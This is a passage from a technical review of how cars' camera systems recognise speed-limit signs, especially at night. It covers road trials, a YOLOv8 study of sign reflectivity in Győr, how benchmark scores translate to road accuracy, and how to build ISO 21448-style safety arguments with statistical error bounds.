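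The size of the sign may matter more. Chidambara Raj and colleagues cite a 2015 review which proposed that motorways use the largest of three sizes of electronic speed sign, and that tunnels use the middle one, or the smallest where space is short. At the same speed, a car has less time to read a smaller sign. Wall-mounted signs may also be at an awkward angle to the camera. A car in a tunnel also loses its satellite signal, so it may be less able to use its map when the camera misses a sign. The cars' trouble in tunnels could therefore come from poorer use of the map as well as poorer reading of signs.

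Flashing signs did better than steadily lit ones in both Victoria and New South Wales. The summary of the trials does not explain why. The flashing signs may have been newer or brighter models, or been better placed. If a sign's pulses restart with each flash, the camera may also catch them at a different point in the cycle, which would give it another chance to see the digits. A tester could separate these explanations by setting one sign to flash on some passes and stay steadily lit on others.

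Transurban reported little about lighting and signs. In New South Wales, it found that changes in light from rain, shadows, glare and tunnel entrances sometimes affected lane keeping. For electronic signs, it reported only that some types, locations and positions were harder to read.

These cars and many of the signs are eight or nine years old. Australia has since revised its standards for electronic signs, and sensors that reduce flicker have become available, but LED signs still caused trouble for a Tesla in 2026.

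### The same signs by day and by night in Győr

None of these tests deliberately varied the light, but Aldoski and Koren (2025) did so with a prototype in *Traffic Sign Detection and Quality Assessment Using YOLOv8*. They filmed the signs on a university campus in Győr, Hungary, by day and by night, and ran the videos through YOLOv8s, a small general-purpose detector. They had trained it on 16,500 sign images, mostly taken by day. They also measured each sign's coefficient of retroreflection with an instrument held against its face.

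For each sign, the researchers recorded a "detection rate" between 0 and 1 from the video frame in which the detector did best. This figure is probably closer to the network's highest confidence in the sign than to a share of signs found. The average was 0.82 by day and 0.83 at night, and the difference was not statistically significant. Yet at night the detector missed 10% of the signs it had found by day.

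The two results can both be true only if the average confidence at night leaves out the signs that the detector missed. If a tenth of the signs had scored 0 and the average was still 0.83, the others would have averaged 0.92 and the standard deviation would be at least 0.28. Aldoski and Koren report a spread of 20% of the average, or about 0.17. Counting the missed signs as 0 would lower the night average to about 0.75. So the equal averages mean only that the detector was as confident at night as by day about the signs it found.

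This fits the earlier point that a poor image need not lower a network's confidence. The signs' average brightness fell from 128 to 42, on a scale from 0 to 255. A measure of sharpness, based on how abruptly neighbouring pixels differ, fell from 8,071 to 1,452. This measure depends on the square of the contrast, so an image with a third of the brightness would score about a ninth as much (roughly 900) even if it were no more blurred. The night images were much darker, but these figures are not evidence that smear was a problem.

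The signs used two European grades of sheeting, of which RA2 is the brighter. The table gives the average score for each grade, ± the standard deviation between signs.

| Sheeting | Average coefficient | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| RA1 | 29 | 0.80 ± 0.17 | 0.83 ± 0.19 |
| RA2 | 187 | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.87 ± 0.08 |

Aldoski and Koren averaged the readings from the background and the symbol, so these coefficients are lower than those for the background alone. They conclude that poor sheeting makes detection erratic at night, and that results become consistently good above a coefficient of about 100. They say this agrees with earlier work on weather and reflectivity by Seraj and colleagues in 2021. Some of their results support their conclusions, including the lowest night scores, which were about 0.25 on RA1 signs and 0.70 on RA2 signs.

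But the RA1 signs varied almost as much by day, when retroreflection makes little difference, so something else must have mattered, perhaps their size, position, age or type. The signs that the detector found by day and missed at night would be better evidence, because each serves as its own control. If nearly all of them had weak sheeting, there would be a strong case that it caused the misses. Aldoski and Koren suggest worn sheeting and glare as reasons for the misses, but do not give the sheeting grade or retroreflection coefficient of the missed signs as a group.

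The campus also made the test easier for the prototype, because street lamps stood along the whole route. A worn sign scatters some of a street lamp's light towards the camera, as white paint would. On an unlit road, only the headlights would light the sign, and the loss of 10% would probably be larger. The training images included photographs taken in Győr, so the detector may have trained on some of the signs it was tested on.

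A simple visual inspection would not have identified the signs the detector scored poorly. Volunteers walked the route by day and rated each sign's visibility, readability and contrast, but their ratings did not correlate even with the detector's daylight scores.

### Day against night in production cars

Very few published tests seem to compare how well the same production cars read signs by day and by night, even for 2024 to 2026. The Zagreb team tested only by day, and the summaries of the Australian motorway trials give no figures for night. The closest evidence comes from the industrial system that missed fewer signs at night than by day on Qualcomm's recordings. That result is based on a supplier's own data and does not show what a driver would have seen on the dashboard.

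Repeating Thatcham's method in the dark would show what drivers experience at night. But it would understate how much worse the camera performs then, because the map would hide many of the camera's misses, as it can in the EU's approval drive.

Testers outside the car industry usually cannot get the camera's own readings, and Babić and colleagues had no technical details of any system they tested. Testers can avoid this problem by using signs that are missing from the car's map, because the car has to read them with its camera. The Zagreb team had already put up some of these signs, and repeating the run after dark with unaltered signs would have taken each car one more lap of a 1.2 km road.

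Driving past the same signs by day and at night also makes a small test more sensitive, because each sign's type, size and position stay the same. Suppose a car passes 60 unmapped signs and reads 49 in both conditions, 8 only by day, 2 only at night and 1 in neither. The comparison between day and night depends on the ten signs read in only one condition. If light made no difference, those ten would split at least as unevenly as 8 to 2 about 11% of the time. With 120 signs and a split of 16 to 4, the probability falls to about 1%.

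Lighting is harder to control on a public road. One night drive can include lit streets, unlit country lanes, wet tarmac and oncoming headlights, and the mix changes from drive to drive. Testers cannot arrange for an oncoming car to appear just as the test car reaches a sign. If ten cars each make one drive, a car that meets more traffic may score worse for that reason alone.

Testing on a closed road avoids many of these problems. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American body funded by insurers, is drafting a rating for speed assistance. Its *Intelligent Speed Assistance Test and Rating Protocol* (2026) puts the tests on a closed track so that drivers do not have to break the limit on public roads. The draft sets requirements for displaying the limit and warning the driver. On a track, testers could also park a car with its headlights on beside a sign, turn off the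 track's lamps and repeat each pass as often as they liked. They could use worn signs that road crews have taken down, and measure the sheeting beforehand as Aldoski and Koren did.

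## What benchmark scores say about performance on the road

Night road tests are scarce, so estimates of how well a recogniser works in the dark usually have to start from a benchmark score, which is the share of test images it recognises correctly. But drivers want to know how often the car will show the right speed limit on the roads they use. Estimating that requires weighting the score by the conditions the car meets, combining results for frames into results for signs and then for speed limits, and allowing for whatever the benchmark left out. Each step can raise or lower the estimate.

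### The mix of conditions

A car's accuracy over a year is an average over conditions:

road accuracy = sum over conditions of (share of signs met in that condition × accuracy in that condition)

Take a classifier that names 99% of signs correctly by day and 72% at night, the night figure that Mishra and Lone found for two networks trained only on daytime images. If the car meets 15% of its signs at night, the classifier's road accuracy is:

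0.85 × 99% + 0.15 × 72% ≈ 95%

A classifier that scores 95% overall can still make 83% of its errors on night signs. Another classifier that scores 97% by day and 84% at night also scores 95% overall, although it makes just over half as many errors at night.

The mix of conditions in a test set may not match what any driver encounters. The first classifier would score 99% on a benchmark photographed entirely by day, such as GTSRB, and 90% on one with a third of its images taken at night. For a nurse who works night shifts and sees half of all signs in the dark, it would be right about 85% of the time.

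The day and night shares have to be counted in signs, because counting hours or kilometres gives different answers. If 15 of every 100 km are driven in the dark, mostly on motorways, and the car passes 0.4 signs per kilometre at night and one per kilometre by day, it meets 6 signs at night and 85 by day. Night then makes up about 7% of the signs.

Jöckel and Kläs (2019), in *Increasing Trust in Data-Driven Model Validation*, proposed a framework for building tests with realistic proportions of different image defects. It degrades clean images according to the conditions in which a car will drive, and uses conditional probabilities because those conditions are linked. For example, a lens is more likely to steam up in cold, wet weather.

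*Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* describes a test that uses this framework. The team generated 2.7 million realistic settings from the historical records of Germany's weather service and road locations in the public map OpenStreetMap. Each setting fixes the strength of nine problems: rain, darkness, haze, low sun, glare from artificial lights, dirt on the sign, dirt on the lens, a steamed-up lens and motion blur. The team applied randomly drawn settings to GTSRB images, so each problem appeared about as often as a car in Germany would meet it. A network trained on degraded images named 91.7% of the signs correctly. The best networks exceed 99% on the clean images, but they are different networks, so the comparison shows only roughly how much these problems reduce accuracy.

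Weather records and a road map don't include traffic volumes, so an empty lane may count as much as a busy ring road. A carmaker could correct this with records from its own cars. The images are a larger weakness because darkened daytime pictures leave out retroreflection and headlight flare. This makes the estimates of how often drivers meet each condition more believable than the accuracies. Real night photographs include these effects, but nobody chose them to match those frequencies. It would make sense to take the frequencies from weather and driving records, and the accuracies from real images labelled for rain, blur and glare, such as INTSD's.

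Weighting benchmark scores cannot make up for a condition that nobody has tested. If low sun affects 2% of signs and the benchmark contains no images of it, road accuracy is uncertain by up to 2 percentage points, which is a lot when all the known errors add up to 5 points.

### From frames to signs

A car films each sign many times, so its accuracy per sign can be much higher than its accuracy per frame. Suppose it reads 72% of frames correctly and takes a majority vote over nine. If the errors in different frames are independent, the vote is right whenever at least five frames are:

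P(at least 5 of 9 right) = sum over k from 5 to 9 of C(9, k) × 0.72^k × 0.28^(9−k) ≈ 92%

Here C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames from nine. The true figure would be slightly higher if the wrong frames gave different answers, because four correct votes could then win.

Independence between frames is a strong assumption, though, because a dirty lens or a line of oncoming headlights can spoil every frame as the car approaches a sign. Systems with the same 72% per frame can therefore have quite different results per sign.

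| How the errors fall | Accuracy per frame | Accuracy after a vote over nine frames |
|---|---|---|
| Independently in each frame | 72% | 92% |
| One approach in five is wholly spoilt, and the rest have 90% of frames right | 72% | 80% |
| Every approach is either wholly right or wholly wrong | 72% | 72% |

Voting across frames can also lower accuracy. If 40% of frames are right and the wrong ones all give the same answer, a majority vote over nine independent frames is right 27% of the time.

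In the German weather experiment, voting over several frames reduced errors much less than it would have if errors in different frames had been independent. The network misclassified 7.89% of single images in sequences of ten. With a majority vote over the frames so far, the error rate averaged 5.57% across the ten steps and was 3.69% at the last one. Some of that improvement came from the sign getting larger. With independent errors and the same 7.89% risk in each frame, a vote over ten frames would have been wrong about 0.03% of the time, less than a hundredth of the measured 3.69%.

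The team kept conditions fixed during each approach to a sign, except for motion blur and glare from artificial lights, which could change. Conditions probably persist in real approaches too, since rain or a dirty lens lasts longer than the few seconds it takes to reach a sign. When the researchers multiplied the error probabilities of successive frames, which would be valid if the errors were independent, the combined estimates were overconfident at almost every level.

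Using multiple frames also improves detection. In *Traffic sign detection for U.S. roads*, Møgelmose, Liu and Trivedi (2014) combined a detector with a tracker that predicts where a sign will appear in the next frame and links the detections that match. The system announced a sign only after three consecutive detections and dropped any track that went unseen for more than two frames. The detector alone found 93.6% of stop signs and 89.2% of warning signs in single frames, with a false detection of each type in roughly one frame out of eleven. With tracking, the system found 76 of 77 stop signs and 60 of 62 warning signs, and announced only three nonexistent signs. Møgelmose and colleagues conclude that good tracking probably matters more than the last two or three percentage points of detection accuracy.

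The researchers didn't try the tracker on American speed-limit signs, because the detector found only 47.7% of them in single frames and produced 1.64 false detections per frame. A simple calculation supports their decision. With nine independent frames, a rule that requires three detections in a row finds more than 99% of signs when the detector succeeds in 93.6% of frames, but only about 42% when it succeeds in 47.7%. Such a rule therefore widens the gap between a good detector and a poor one. If a detector is good by day and poor at night, its performance could drop more at night than its single-frame scores suggest. This may have happened with the prototype that missed 18 of 39 signs.

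Many production cars also store a recognised sign until they have passed it, as did three of the four models tested in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. A frame-by-frame benchmark cannot measure how often this helps a car on a dark road or makes it keep a wrong reading.

### From signs to the displayed limit

Suppose a car passes 100 signs that change the speed limit on a night drive. Its camera reads 80 correctly, misreads 2 and misses 18. The software uses the camera's reading if there is one and the map's limit otherwise, and the map is right 90% of the time. The map then supplies the correct limit for about 16 of the 18 missed signs, so the display is right after about 96 of the 100 signs.

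If the map is old and right only 60% of the time, the display is right after 91 signs, although the camera performs as before. If the car has the better map but six of the camera's 80 correct readings come from signs that do not apply to this car, such as those for an exit lane, the display is right after 90 signs. With the better map and a broken camera, the display would also be right after 90.

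The displayed limit, whether right or wrong, is therefore poor evidence of what the camera read, and nobody can work out the cameras' readings from Thatcham's scores.

Even in good light, a system can read a number correctly and still display the wrong limit. Auto.cz describes a drive through Prague in a car that Valeo's engineers were using to demonstrate the system. The car recognised a bent 20 sign with a faded red rim, but when it passed a bus at a stop, it displayed 100, which it had read from a sticker on the bus. Early systems often made this mistake with lorries and buses. A benchmark of cropped signs cannot test for it unless it includes stickers as examples to reject.

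Ignoring signs in unusual places prevents some false readings, but it can also make the system miss real speed limits. Valeo's Hana Stolařová told Auto.cz that the system mostly reads signs on the right, to avoid picking up advertisements and signs that vandals have turned round. In Germany, however, the sign marking the end of a town often stands on the left.

Some errors come from differences in traffic law. In the Czech Republic, a junction ends a speed limit set by a sign, but in Germany and Austria it does not. The map data would allow software to apply the Czech rule, but carmakers do not ask for this, according to Auto.cz. Even a car that reads every sign perfectly will therefore show the old limit after such a junction and warn a driver who is going at a legal speed. Polish drivers have the same problem.

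The display alone often doesn't show which step failed. *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* (2021) includes a photograph of a BMW showing 80 mph in a 30 mph urban area. It also shows speed-limit stickers on the back of a lorry's trailer, a possible source of such a reading. A misread 30 or a wrong map entry would look the same on the dashboard. The paper also reports that the BMW recognised stop signs on posts but not one held by a school crossing guard, and benchmarks of roadside signs rarely include handheld signs like this.

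A correct display doesn't show that the camera read every sign, because many signs repeat a limit that already applies. If a road has a 50 sign at the start and nine reminders along it, a camera that reads only the first sign has a recall of 10%, but the display is correct for the whole road. The missed reminders would matter only to a car that had missed the first sign or joined the road partway along.

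### What the benchmark leaves out

Besides the unreadable frames that annotators discard, a benchmark leaves out many countries and cameras, and it contains few examples of rare signs.

Møgelmose and colleagues built their own version of a method that had found every prohibitory sign in the German detection benchmark, GTSDB. Their version found 93% of those signs, but when they trained it on American signs, it found fewer than half of the speed-limit signs. European speed-limit signs are round with a red rim, while American ones are white rectangles with black text, so colour and outline are of little use to the detector. Some researchers had suggested, based on the German scores, that sign detection was largely solved.

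*Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* tests modern classifiers across borders in a more controlled way. The team scored 19 networks on ten existing sign datasets. For each national dataset, it retrained every network without any images from that region. ResNet50, a widely used network, scored 94.9% on German signs (GTSRB), 85.0% on Slovenian signs and 84.6% on Polish signs. A carmaker that tested this network only on the German signs would have expected an error rate of about 5% in Poland, but the rate on the Polish signs was about 15%.

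Changing the camera and the city can have a similar effect, and the ranking of detectors partly reversed between INTSD and CNTSSS. A mixed training set may help. Mishra and Lone trained one network on both datasets with a shared list of 44 classes, and report that adding INTSD made it more robust across the two without lowering its results on CNTSSS.

Overall scores also hide differences in accuracy on rare signs. On the whole TS-1M test set, ResNet50 and the much smaller MobileNetV3 score almost the same, at 92.6% and 92.7%. On sign types with fewer than 40 test images, ResNet50 scores 83.8% and MobileNetV3 only 80.9%. The vision-language model CLIP falls only from 95.3% to 92.9%. A carmaker comparing ResNet50 and MobileNetV3 on overall accuracy alone would miss that MobileNetV3 fails more often on rare signs.

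TS-1M combines existing datasets with images from the internet, so signs that are rare in it are not always rare on the road. A sign's rarity also doesn't indicate how much harm an error would cause. Missing one no-entry sign can do more harm than missing a hundred parking signs. A score meant to measure safety would weight each sign type by how often cars encounter it and by the harm an error causes.

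### How well one score predicts another

Despite all these gaps, benchmark scores might still predict road accuracy if the two rise and fall together. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested this idea on other kinds of images. They trained more than 3,000 models, scored each one on images like its training data and on images from somewhere else, and plotted one score against the other. On many pairs of datasets, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line once they had converted the accuracies as follows:

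z(new accuracy) = a × z(old accuracy) + b

Here z converts an accuracy into a position on the normal distribution, so 90% becomes 1.28, 95% becomes 1.64 and 99% becomes 2.33. The constants a and b depend on the pair of datasets. For satellite images from later years, the line explained 98% of the variation between models. Wildlife photographs from cameras in new places are perhaps the closest parallel to signs on new roads. For these, the line explained 88% of the variation among models first trained on a large general set of photographs, and 54% among the others.

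The line rarely gives equal accuracy on both sets of images. For example, if a is 1 and b is −1, models that score 99%, 95% and 90% on the benchmark score 91%, 74% and 61% on the new images. The gap between the two best models grows from 4 points to 17. Small differences near the top of a benchmark can therefore become large differences on new images, if they are real and the line holds.

But Miller and colleagues found exceptions that are relevant to night driving. When they added random noise to images, the scores did not follow a clean line. The scores also varied widely when models looked for tumours in tissue images from a hospital that was not in the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% on the new one. The hospitals differed mainly in how they stained and photographed the tissue. A change from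 day to night adds noise and a change of camera alters the imaging, so sign recognition may not follow a line in these cases either, and this needs checking.

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows that models with higher accuracy on familiar data can have lower accuracy on new data when the training labels contain errors and the images contain many irrelevant features. To fit a wrong label, a network has to use details unrelated to the sign, such as the wall behind it, and these details differ on other streets.

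In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) tested whether network designs that score better on ImageNet, a large set of web photographs used for over a decade to compare networks, also do better on practical tasks. They retrained 19 networks on six such tasks, including grading eye disease and identifying leaf diseases. On four of the six, a network that was 10 points better on ImageNet gained less than half a point on the task. Changing the training images often helped more than using a newer design, as also happened when researchers added night images to sign training sets.

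*Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* compares 19 networks and finds a rank correlation of about 0.84 between accuracy on TS-1M's own test set and average accuracy on the ten held-out datasets. A large and varied benchmark therefore predicts the average result elsewhere quite well, but single datasets are much worse predictors. The rank correlation between results on the German and Polish signs is about −0.28. ResNet50 came third on the German signs and last on the Polish ones, while CLIP went from twelfth to first. On GTSRB, 17 of the 19 networks scored within about a point of one another, so their ranking depends on small differences in accuracy.

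None of these results measure how well a car recognises signs on the road. The same paper includes a trial in which a test vehicle drove 1.4 km of university roads and placed 34 signs on a three-dimensional map, but the trial demonstrates map-making and does not compare accuracy on the road with accuracy on the benchmark.

It would help to be able to estimate a model's accuracy on new night images without labelling them. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares ten methods for doing this on 29 datasets. Many worked well on artificially corrupted images, which researchers had usually used to test them. When the new images came from a different collection process, fewer than half of the methods achieved a rank correlation above 0.7 between estimated and true accuracies. Using a new camera on new roads also changes how images are collected.

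### Why benchmarks are still worth running

Road tests are slow, and their conditions never repeat exactly. Thatcham needed more than three weeks to test three cars, while MobileNetV3 can process all 233,611 images in the TS-1M test set in about nine minutes on one graphics card. A carmaker can rerun a benchmark on exactly the same images after every software update, so even small differences between versions can show up.

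Benchmarks also test the recogniser alone. A network classifying a cropped image of a sign at night can't use a map or earlier frames, so a misreading is a failure of vision. In a car, the map and voting across frames might hide that failure. A poor benchmark score at night is therefore stronger evidence of a problem than a good score is of safety.

Rendered images allow more controlled tests because a tester can change one factor without changing anything else. *Synset Signset Germany* contains 105,500 computer-generated images of 211 German sign types, with physically correct lighting and artificial dirt and wear. It includes signs that Germany introduced in 2020, which are missing from older photographs. A tester could lower the sun by 5° or add dirt to one sign and see how the network's output changes.

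The bus sticker error in Prague shows why repeatable tests are useful. After the drive, Stolařová worked at a laptop for a while and took the journalists out again, and the error did not recur. She may have fixed it, or the second drive may not have included a similar bus at the same angle. Running the new software on the video from the first drive would have shown whether she had fixed it.

The same technique could relate benchmark scores to accuracy on the road. A carmaker could record raw video on ordinary night drives, list the signs from a daytime pass over the same route, and run ten different networks on the recording. With 400 signs on the route, the standard error of each network's accuracy would be about 2 percentage points. The recording would include roads and weather in their natural proportions. Plotting the ten results against the networks' benchmark scores would show whether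 the points fall on a line and how far accuracy on the road falls below the benchmark scores.

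## Building a safety argument for sign recognition

A safety argument includes a list of the ways a system could contribute to harm, a claim that the remaining risk is acceptable, and evidence for each claim. Benchmark scores and road tests can serve as evidence, but they do not show how much harm an error does, because that depends on what the car does with the reading.

### What each error can cause

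| Error | Car that only warns | Car that sets its own cruising speed | Car that drives itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses a 50 sign after a stretch at 80 | Gives no warning below 80 | Holds 80 until the driver brakes | Holds 80 with nobody checking |
| Reads a 50 sign as 80 | Gives no warning below 80 | Speeds up to 80 | Speeds up to 80 with nobody checking |
| Reads an 80 sign as 50 | Warns a driver who is within the limit | Slows to 50 in faster traffic | Slows to 50, and nobody overrides it |

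Reading a limit too high is usually the most dangerous of these errors. A car braking at 7 m/s² from 50 km/h stops in about 14 m, while one braking equally hard from 80 km/h is still travelling at 62 km/h after that distance. Missing a sign that lowers the limit has much the same effect, but missing one that raises it causes only needless warnings or slow driving.

Misreading a speed limit as lower than it is can also cause a crash, because the drivers behind do not expect the car to slow down. Suppose a car slows from 100 to 50 km/h and the driver behind brakes equally hard but starts 1.5 seconds later. The gap shrinks by about 21 m. A driver two seconds (56 m) behind has room for this, but one 15 m behind would hit the car. The only official evidence on needless slowing is indirect. In July 2026 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) closed its evaluation of unexpected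 slowing in 695,000 Teslas, citing low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

In the most relevant case for self-driving cars, a petition alleges that Tesla's robotaxis exceed posted speed limits in active school zones (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). NHTSA opened the petition for review on 9 October 2026, with four reported incidents and no crashes, and has not established a cause. The car must read the sign and also work out whether the school-zone limit applies at that hour.

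False warnings do harm less directly. If a driver passes 20 speed limit changes a day and the car shows too low a limit after 2% of them, the driver could get a needless warning every two or three days. A driver who switches ISA off in annoyance also loses the correct warnings. Most driving takes place by day, so daytime errors may lead drivers to switch ISA off and leave them without warnings at night.

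### Unsafe behaviour without a fault

Carmakers' established standard, ISO 26262, covers hazards that arise when electronics or software malfunction. But a camera facing oncoming headlights can misread a sign when nothing has malfunctioned. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022), covers hazards of this kind.

The standard separates a weakness in the system from the circumstance that exposes it, which ISO calls a triggering condition. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The triggering condition is whatever made the sign look like a vehicle, and the weakness is the software's poor accuracy. The specification can also be weak, as when designers leave out an uncommon sign and the system cannot process it. Sweden's redrawn children sign exposed this kind of weakness.

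ISO sets the goal as the absence of unreasonable risk, meaning risk that society would judge unacceptable, but gives no numerical limit. The carmaker chooses an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum rate of incidents, and then a validation target, a test result that would show the system meets the criterion.

ISO 21448 applies especially to emergency systems and to cars that automate at least part of the steering or speed control. Cruise control that adopts the recognised speed limit clearly qualifies. In its table of levels, ISO classes a system that only warns as "no driving automation" and marks the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which a system is meant to work, as not applicable at that level. A carmaker could therefore argue that the standard hardly concerns its warning system, but it could still define an ODD for that system.

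In December 2024 ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, which extends both earlier standards to the AI parts of a vehicle. It includes guidance on analysing datasets for safety and on periodically re-evaluating the safety argument after the car goes on sale. ISO explains that AI has too many uses, and changes too fast, for detailed requirements. The document instead offers principles for building an argument for each project, and leaves hazard analysis to the vehicle-level standards. Two carmakers could follow all three documents and still tolerate very different error rates on night signs.

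### Night glare as a triggering condition

Suppose a carmaker is developing cruise control that adopts each new speed limit without asking the driver. It must first decide whether to include oncoming headlights in the system's operational design domain (ODD). Excluding them would mean switching the function off on most two-way roads at night, so the carmaker includes them.

The next step is to identify the hazard. In this example, glare makes the camera read a 50 sign as an 80, and the car speeds up. Until tests show that glare causes such misreadings, ISO calls it a potential triggering condition. Engineers can test this on a track, using a parked car's headlights to create the glare.

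The carmaker then needs an acceptance criterion. ISO suggests deriving one from accident statistics, or comparing the hazard with something drivers already control, such as a gust of wind pushing the car sideways. Unwanted acceleration could be compared with coasting downhill. Ignoring drag, a car coasting down a 5% slope accelerates at just under 0.5 m/s². If the cruise control never accelerated faster than that after a new sign, the car would take 17 seconds to go from 50 to 80 km/h, about twice as long as at 1 m/s². The comparison is imperfect because drivers can see a hill coming.

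A rate-based criterion needs an estimate of how often cars meet the condition. The numbers here are illustrative:

- A car drives 15,000 km a year, 15% of it at night, and meets a new limit every 4 km, so it passes about 560 such signs a year in the dark.
- Glare affects 10% of them, or 56.
- The carmaker accepts one uncorrected acceleration per 100 cars per year.
- Drivers notice and correct nine out of ten.

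The system may then misread a sign as showing too high a speed limit 0.1 times per car per year, or about once in 560 signs with glare. If drivers correct only half of the errors, the allowance shrinks to one in 2,800, so the assumption about drivers matters as much as software quality. Even under the first assumption, 100,000 cars could together accelerate wrongly 1,000 times a year without the driver correcting the error, and the carmaker would have to defend that as reasonable.

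If the system misses its target, ISO's options include changing the system, for example by fitting a better sensor, restricting the function, and handing control back to the driver. A simple restriction would let the camera lower the set speed during glare but not raise it. This would prevent the unwanted acceleration only if the car detects the glare, and it would not help if the camera misses a 50 sign after a stretch with a limit of 80.

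Engineers then test the known scenarios and search for unknown ones, such as glare combined with a wet windscreen, before deciding on release. The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 added a clause on the period after release, because some triggering conditions are discovered only when many people use the car.

### How many signs without an error

A clean test run does not prove that the error rate is zero. If a system misreads each sign with probability p, and the signs are independent, its chance of reading n signs without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

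(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

Showing that a car misreads fewer than one in 1,000 signs at night therefore takes about 3,000 encounters without an error. If the car misreads one sign, the number rises to about 4,700. With a new limit every 4 km, 3,000 encounters take 12,000 km of night driving. The EU test's 60 km of darkness includes about 15 changes of limit, and reading them all correctly would show only that the error rate is below about 18%.

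A system that only just meets the target will probably fail the test. With a true error rate of one in 1,000, it has a 5% chance of reading 3,000 signs without an error. At one in 10,000, the chance is 74%. To have a good chance of passing, a carmaker needs software roughly ten times better than the target, or a longer test that allows a few errors.

Passing the same signs repeatedly adds less evidence than passing new ones. If a car passes each sign m times, and the results of those passes have a correlation of ρ, the equivalent number of independent encounters is:

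n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With 300 signs, ten passes each and a correlation of 0.5, 3,000 passes provide about as much evidence as 545 independent passes. The upper bound rises from 0.1% to 0.55%. Frames from a single approach are even more alike, so counting 30 frames as 30 trials would greatly overstate the evidence.

Each condition with its own requirement also needs its own signs. Showing that a system meets the glare target of one misreading in 560 takes about 1,700 signs with glare, all read correctly. If glare affects a tenth of night signs, collecting that many in ordinary driving would take 67,000 km. Testers can produce glare much faster on a track, but with less variety in signs and backgrounds.

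Engineers can rerun recorded drives after each software update, but a clean result on a recording is no longer independent evidence once they have used the errors found in it to improve the software.

### Requirements based on what people can see

The calculation assumes a target error rate. Comparing the software with people is one way to set a requirement without choosing a rate. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) propose that if degrading an image does not affect people's answers, it should not affect the software's either.

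Researchers degraded images in eight ways, including blur, noise and changes of brightness, and measured how much each image had changed on a scale where 0 means no visible loss and values near 1 mean that little of the original remains. About 2,000 online participants saw pictures for a fifth of a second each and chose between "car" and "not car". The researchers then found the point at which people's accuracy dropped significantly, which was 0.84 for artificial frost. Software meets the first requirement if it is as accurate on frosted images up to 0.84 as on the originals.

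A second requirement is that the software's answers stay the same when the image changes, whether or not they were right. This test needs no labelled images, so a carmaker could run it on ordinary road video and artificially degraded copies. The test cannot detect a network that gives the same wrong answer to both versions.

Hu and colleagues tested 13 networks, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. The shortfalls varied widely. On small, low-resolution pictures, one network's accuracy fell by 8 points when the contrast changed. On ordinary photographs, the losses were about half a point or less.

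The pass rule was too strict to show much about those small losses. ResNet50, a standard network, scored 99.53% on clean photographs and 99.08% on noisy ones, a difference of 0.45 points with a standard deviation of 0.61. To pass with that much uncertainty, it would have needed to score a full point higher on the noisy images than on the clean ones, which would have put it above 100%. A rule that allowed a loss of up to 2 points would have passed ResNet50 and still failed the network that lost 8.

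Telling a car from other objects is much easier than telling a 50 sign from an 80 sign, so a carmaker would need to repeat the experiment with road signs. It would also need to repeat it for each type of image, because the threshold for frost fell from 0.84 on ordinary photographs to 0.61 on low-resolution ones. This is practical, since the experiment needed 5,000 answers for each type of degradation, or about 17 minutes of total viewing time.

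The participants also looked at camera images, whereas a driver looks at the road. If flare hides a sign in the camera image, a person looking at that image cannot read the sign either, so software that misses it can still meet the requirement even if the driver could read the sign directly. Matching people is a modest goal for a car that only warns, because the warning is most useful for signs that the driver has missed. It is a more natural minimum standard for a car that drives itself.

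### Estimating uncertainty while driving

A requirement on average accuracy does not show whether the car's latest reading is reliable. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE, describes a way to estimate this. The team tested it on the German sign images that they had degraded according to weather records.

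The wrapper is separate software that treats the classifier as a black box. A decision tree sorts images into groups by conditions such as rain, darkness and dirt on the lens. For each group, the team counted the classifier's errors on images it had not trained on, and calculated an upper bound on the error rate with 99.9% confidence. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) calls such an estimate "dependable", unlike the network's own scores, which carry no statistical guarantee.

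The new version also uses earlier frames from the same approach to a sign. It considers the number of frames, the share that agree with the majority answer, the total certainty of those frames, and the number of different answers. The share of agreeing frames and their total certainty were enough to achieve the best result.

In 65.9% of cases, the wrapper gave its lowest estimate, a chance of error of at most 0.72%. A car could act only on those readings and otherwise wait for another frame or report that it cannot read the sign. The team also measured the average squared gap between the estimated probability of error and the actual outcome, where lower is better. This fell from 0.066 for single frames to 0.050 with majority voting, and to 0.036 when the wrapper also used the earlier frames. On the test images, the estimates were never measurably overconfident.

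The support for the 99.9% confidence is weaker than it appears. At that level, 3 / n becomes 6.9 / n, so a bound of 0.72% needs at least 960 error-free samples. There were many more images than that, but they came from only 392 physical signs, each copied 28 times under different conditions. If errors depend mainly on the sign, even a perfect result on 392 signs would only establish a bound of about 1.8%. It is reassuring that the test signs were different ones, but they were degraded by the same software, which imitated glare from artificial lights and did not imitate retroreflection.

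A car using the method would have to measure rain, darkness, dirt and glare reliably, because the estimate depends on them. The decision tree also has fixed boundaries, so a slight change in conditions can move an image into a different group and abruptly change the estimate. A carmaker would need to recalibrate the wrapper on real night drives before using its numbers in a safety argument.

The wrapper can also check whether the car is outside its ODD. If the classifier was trained only on German signs, for example, the wrapper could use satellite positioning to detect that the car has left Germany.

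### Tesla's cameras in reduced visibility

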